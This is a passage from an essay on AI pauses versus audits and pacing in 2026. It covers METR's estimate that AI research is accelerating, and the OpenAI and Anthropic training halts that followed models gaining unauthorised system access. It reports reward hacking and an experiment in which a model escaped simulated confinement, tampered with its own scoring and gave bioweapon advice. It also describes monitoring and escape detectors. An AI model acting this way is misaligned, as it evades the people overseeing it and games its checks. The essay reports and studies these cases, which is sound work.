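Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR itself discloses strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some lab staff. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. The comparison with banks is weakest on this last point, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The social ties are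 harder to address, because few people outside this small field know how to assess a frontier model.

### Whether the two were ever alternatives

An audit slows AI development only if a bad result stops training or release. Such an audit is therefore a conditional pause. Anthropic's 2023 policy took this form, requiring tests for dangerous capabilities and a halt if the safety measures were not ready.

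A pause also needs something like an audit. The open letter called for a pause that was "public and verifiable", but in April 2023 the public had only Altman's word that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. Piper's plan required both a pause and audits, since pausing at the brink depends on someone recognising when it has been reached.

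The letter's pause would have started on a fixed date, whatever GPT-4 could do, while a halt that depends on an audit starts only when tests find a problem and disrupts a developer's work little until then. That probably helps explain why companies have been more willing to accept audits. No lab agreed to the 2023 pause, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. Audits can also apply to every developer at once, as Piper wanted.

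Piper's main complaint about pauses was that they are hard to enforce, and audits help with this less than she hoped, because someone still has to make a developer stop when its model fails. Anthropic gave up its conditional halt because rivals might carry on without it, which would have been an equally good reason to refuse the letter's pause. A conditional halt also needs tests good enough to trigger it, and Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A pause on a fixed date doesn't need such tests, which is a real advantage of the letter's crude proposal that Piper did not discuss.

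By November 2026, Amodei, the best-known advocate of embedded evaluators, no longer treated audits as a substitute for slowing down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would combine audits and embedded evaluators with limits on the speed of development, although he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Without such a law, evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can publish a warning, within the limits of their agreements, but the companies decide whether to stop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

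## Pausing at the brink: the test of 2026

If the companies decide whether to stop, Piper's main proposal depends on what they do when they have the most to lose by stopping. Her plan, published on Planned Obsolescence, requires someone to recognise the brink, the point at which the next model could make humans obsolete, before that model is trained. The developer must then stop, and be able to stay stopped while its rivals could go on. In 2023 nobody could check whether any of this was realistic. The events of 2026 are fairly encouraging about whether developers will stop, less encouraging about whether anyone will recognise the brink in time, and discouraging about whether developers can stay stopped.

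### Recognising the brink

Piper doubted forecasts that AI could replace people entirely within three to five years of her post, or between March 2026 and March 2028. March 2026 has passed without such an AI, but the 2028 date looks less far-fetched than it did. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, which has the company's model Claude leading its research by mid-2027 and perhaps doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Automating AI research is narrower than making humans obsolete, but Piper and Cotra expected it to lead quickly to superhuman systems, so the speed of AI research is the obvious thing to watch.

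METR made the most thorough public attempt to measure it at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

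METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica reports that it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A note that METR (2026) had published in July based its estimate on code output instead. Anthropic's researchers were producing about eight times as much code as before. If they used to spend half their time coding, and if their total output follows a standard economic formula, that output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Their research as a whole would speed up by less if experiments still have to wait for computing power.

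The acceleration surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If specialists can miss a doubling until someone looks inside the company, they could also miss the brink.

Google DeepMind described its own progress quite differently. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that in October the company found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that in November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement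 as a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both statements could be true, since AI help might have kept progress on trend while further gains became harder to find. But it would be hard to tell from them where the brink is.

Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speed-up of its research at less than double. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models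 "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Cotra had read METR's findings and Anthropic's policy a few days earlier and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

A forward-looking threshold suits Piper's plan, because at the brink the danger comes from the next model. But Anthropic had released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the day before the filing. Outsiders also have little evidence to assess. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to read it. Piper wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that legislators should see the full version.

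### The halts of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, after AI models under test gained access to real computer systems without permission. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts. The model can learn to cheat for a better score, which developers call reward hacking.

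OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI used the time to extend its monitoring and to attack its own research environments in search of weaknesses. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained and tested at a smaller scale, and gave no date for starting that run.

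Besides the incident, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never paused development over safety before. OpenAI kept this commitment in part, since some Astra training continued under stricter security. Even so, the case supports the value of written commitments more than Anthropic's decision in February to drop its own does.

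Safety also came to require ongoing monitoring, which OpenAI estimated adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. Detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

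Anthropic's halt was narrower. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that the company paused only higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and settings in which a model practises, and only for models it had not yet released. The pause lasted several weeks, while staff built a detector for escape attempts. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better detector.

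The public learned of this only afterwards. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own halt, which was probably already under way when the article appeared.

| Halt | What stops | For how long | What must happen first |
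|---|---|---|---|
| Early pause, proposed in 2023 | All training of models stronger than GPT-4 | At least six months | Labs and outside experts agree on safety protocols |
| OpenAI, main halt | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | One run that had not begun | No date given | Smaller runs provide more evidence of alignment |
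| Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | New detectors or manual review |
| Pause at the brink | Training of the next model | As long as necessary | Alignment work catches up |

OpenAI's decision about its largest run comes closest to Piper's ideal of repeated pauses for testing, because the company was waiting for evidence from smaller runs before attempting a larger one. Anthropic had done something similar in April, before the incidents, when it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than a tenth of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat, and put those back only after fixing them.

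The main halts were otherwise very different from a pause at the brink. Both companies restarted most of the work once they had better containment and monitoring, which are much easier than alignment. They also released new models soon afterwards. Anthropic published its safety assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 about a month after disclosing its halt, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. By December OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, which came from the line that had worried the company in August.

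Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, called the changes "a good first step". He told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that the field needs all the leading companies to slow down predictably and verifiably, which case-by-case decisions cannot ensure. An accident prompted each of the August halts, but Piper's plan has to take effect before an accident happens.

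### Staying stopped while others can go on

By then the companies had begun to discuss slowing down together. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a mechanism through which the leading labs could slow or pause the training of frontier models, to give alignment research and institutions time to adapt. Fudan University, in Shanghai, noted that the proposal came with strict limitations. Anthropic was offering to pause jointly with other labs, which is easier to promise than pausing alone.

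In July employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people have now signed. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The signatories write that the companies may be close to automating AI research and that each is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

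The signatories asked for less than the 2023 open letter did. They want the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomes the statement but criticizes it for not going far enough. Still, a government cannot enforce a slower pace without such tools, and the 2023 signatories wanted an immediate pause without having them.

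Amodei turned the idea into a plan in September. He defines pacing as giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders to confirm that they have. It does not mean halting training. His first step is to embed evaluators in every frontier company. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

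He hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Todd's extrapolation gives an idea of how strict the limits would have to be. If AI would otherwise do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, about thirteen months from now, a two-week halt would gain at most two weeks, and halving the pace from now on would gain another thirteen months. Gaining two years would mean cutting the pace to about a third.

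The law Amodei proposed in November would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He rejects a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that it could not be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". That is close to Piper's proposal, but Anthropic would decide when to stop, and it would have to do so without the assurance about rivals that its safety policy now treats as essential.

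A speed limit may also be harder to enforce than a halt. An inspector can check whether a company has stopped by looking for large training runs. Enforcing a speed limit requires measuring how fast capabilities are improving, and METR, after eleven weeks at Anthropic, could not rule out either 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. A company could exceed a limit by half and plausibly deny it. Companies would give up much less by pacing than by pausing, which makes pacing easier to agree to, but enforcing it requires better ways to measure progress than anyone has yet.

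Altman and Musk supported slower progress. Zuckerberg wants each company to handle its own safety, but Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' statement. Some critics suspect a commercial motive, much as Piper wondered about Musk's in 2023, and they have some reason to. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars. A rule can protect the leading companies and still make everyone safer, but lawmakers should hesitate to let those companies write it.

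The American government has so far encouraged more than it has required. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The White House has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. That could help after an accident, but it would not let either country check whether the other had stopped training. Amodei's plan has met opposition in China. He also wants to keep restricting exports there while seeking the country's cooperation, which is unlikely to make agreement easier.

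Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. As Reason explains in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. The bill has not become law. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which is not far from the speed limit that Amodei wants. Either ban would mean that no American company had to stop alone, but neither would bind developers in China.

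### Stopping early or late

Michael Dickens, who wants a pause as soon as possible, thinks waiting makes all of this harder. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026), he first argues that AI that can do most jobs as well as skilled people will be enormously valuable, so companies and their lobbyists will resist a halt more fiercely than they would have earlier. A reader added that share offerings could make this worse.

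Dickens also argues that an AI able to speed up safety research can speed up capabilities research, and will probably be better at it because the results are easier to measure. In 2023 only a handful of companies could have trained anything larger than GPT-4, but if one person in a garage can do what once took a team of specialists, a government will struggle to catch secret work. This is a serious problem for Piper's plan, which relies on existing models to help with alignment during the pause, because the same models could help anyone who wanted to break it.

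He also doubts that a leading developer would give up its lead at the last minute. The company would have to accept a sure loss of profit to avoid a disaster that might not happen, and it would be under great pressure to persuade itself that the risk was small. The August halts are mild evidence against him, since both companies accepted real delays. But the delays were short and for repairs, and neither company had to give up its place in the market.

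On the other side, researchers learn far more from studying late models than early ones, as Amodei argues. Tom Davidson, who researches how quickly AI might accelerate its own development, would tentatively choose an international pause in two years over one now, though he supports efforts to bring a pause closer.

In research after the incidents, for example, Anthropic staff deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, then tested it in simulations of recent incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated confinement and attack other simulated systems. It would also tamper with its own scoring and give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Earlier versions of the same model and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The researchers had traced dangerous behaviour to a fault in training that a developer can find and fix. GPT-4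 would have been a poor subject for this experiment, which involved long sequences of independent actions.

Anthropic did this work without a general pause, so the work does not prove that one is necessary. But the company admits that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. More time would have directly helped with the checking, even without any new discovery about alignment.

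Dickens concedes that the politics could become easier. If AI starts to take people's jobs, public anger might outweigh the companies' interest in continuing. Even then, one country might stop while others went on. Holden Karnofsky had warned of such a "partial pause" in *We're not ready* (2023), fearing that a call to stop immediately could lead to mandatory halts in some countries but not others.

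The choice between pausing early and pausing late may already have narrowed. Dickens notes in a footnote that governments might not have the political support and rules they need until AI reaches human level, in which case pausing "as soon as possible" would mean pausing then anyway.
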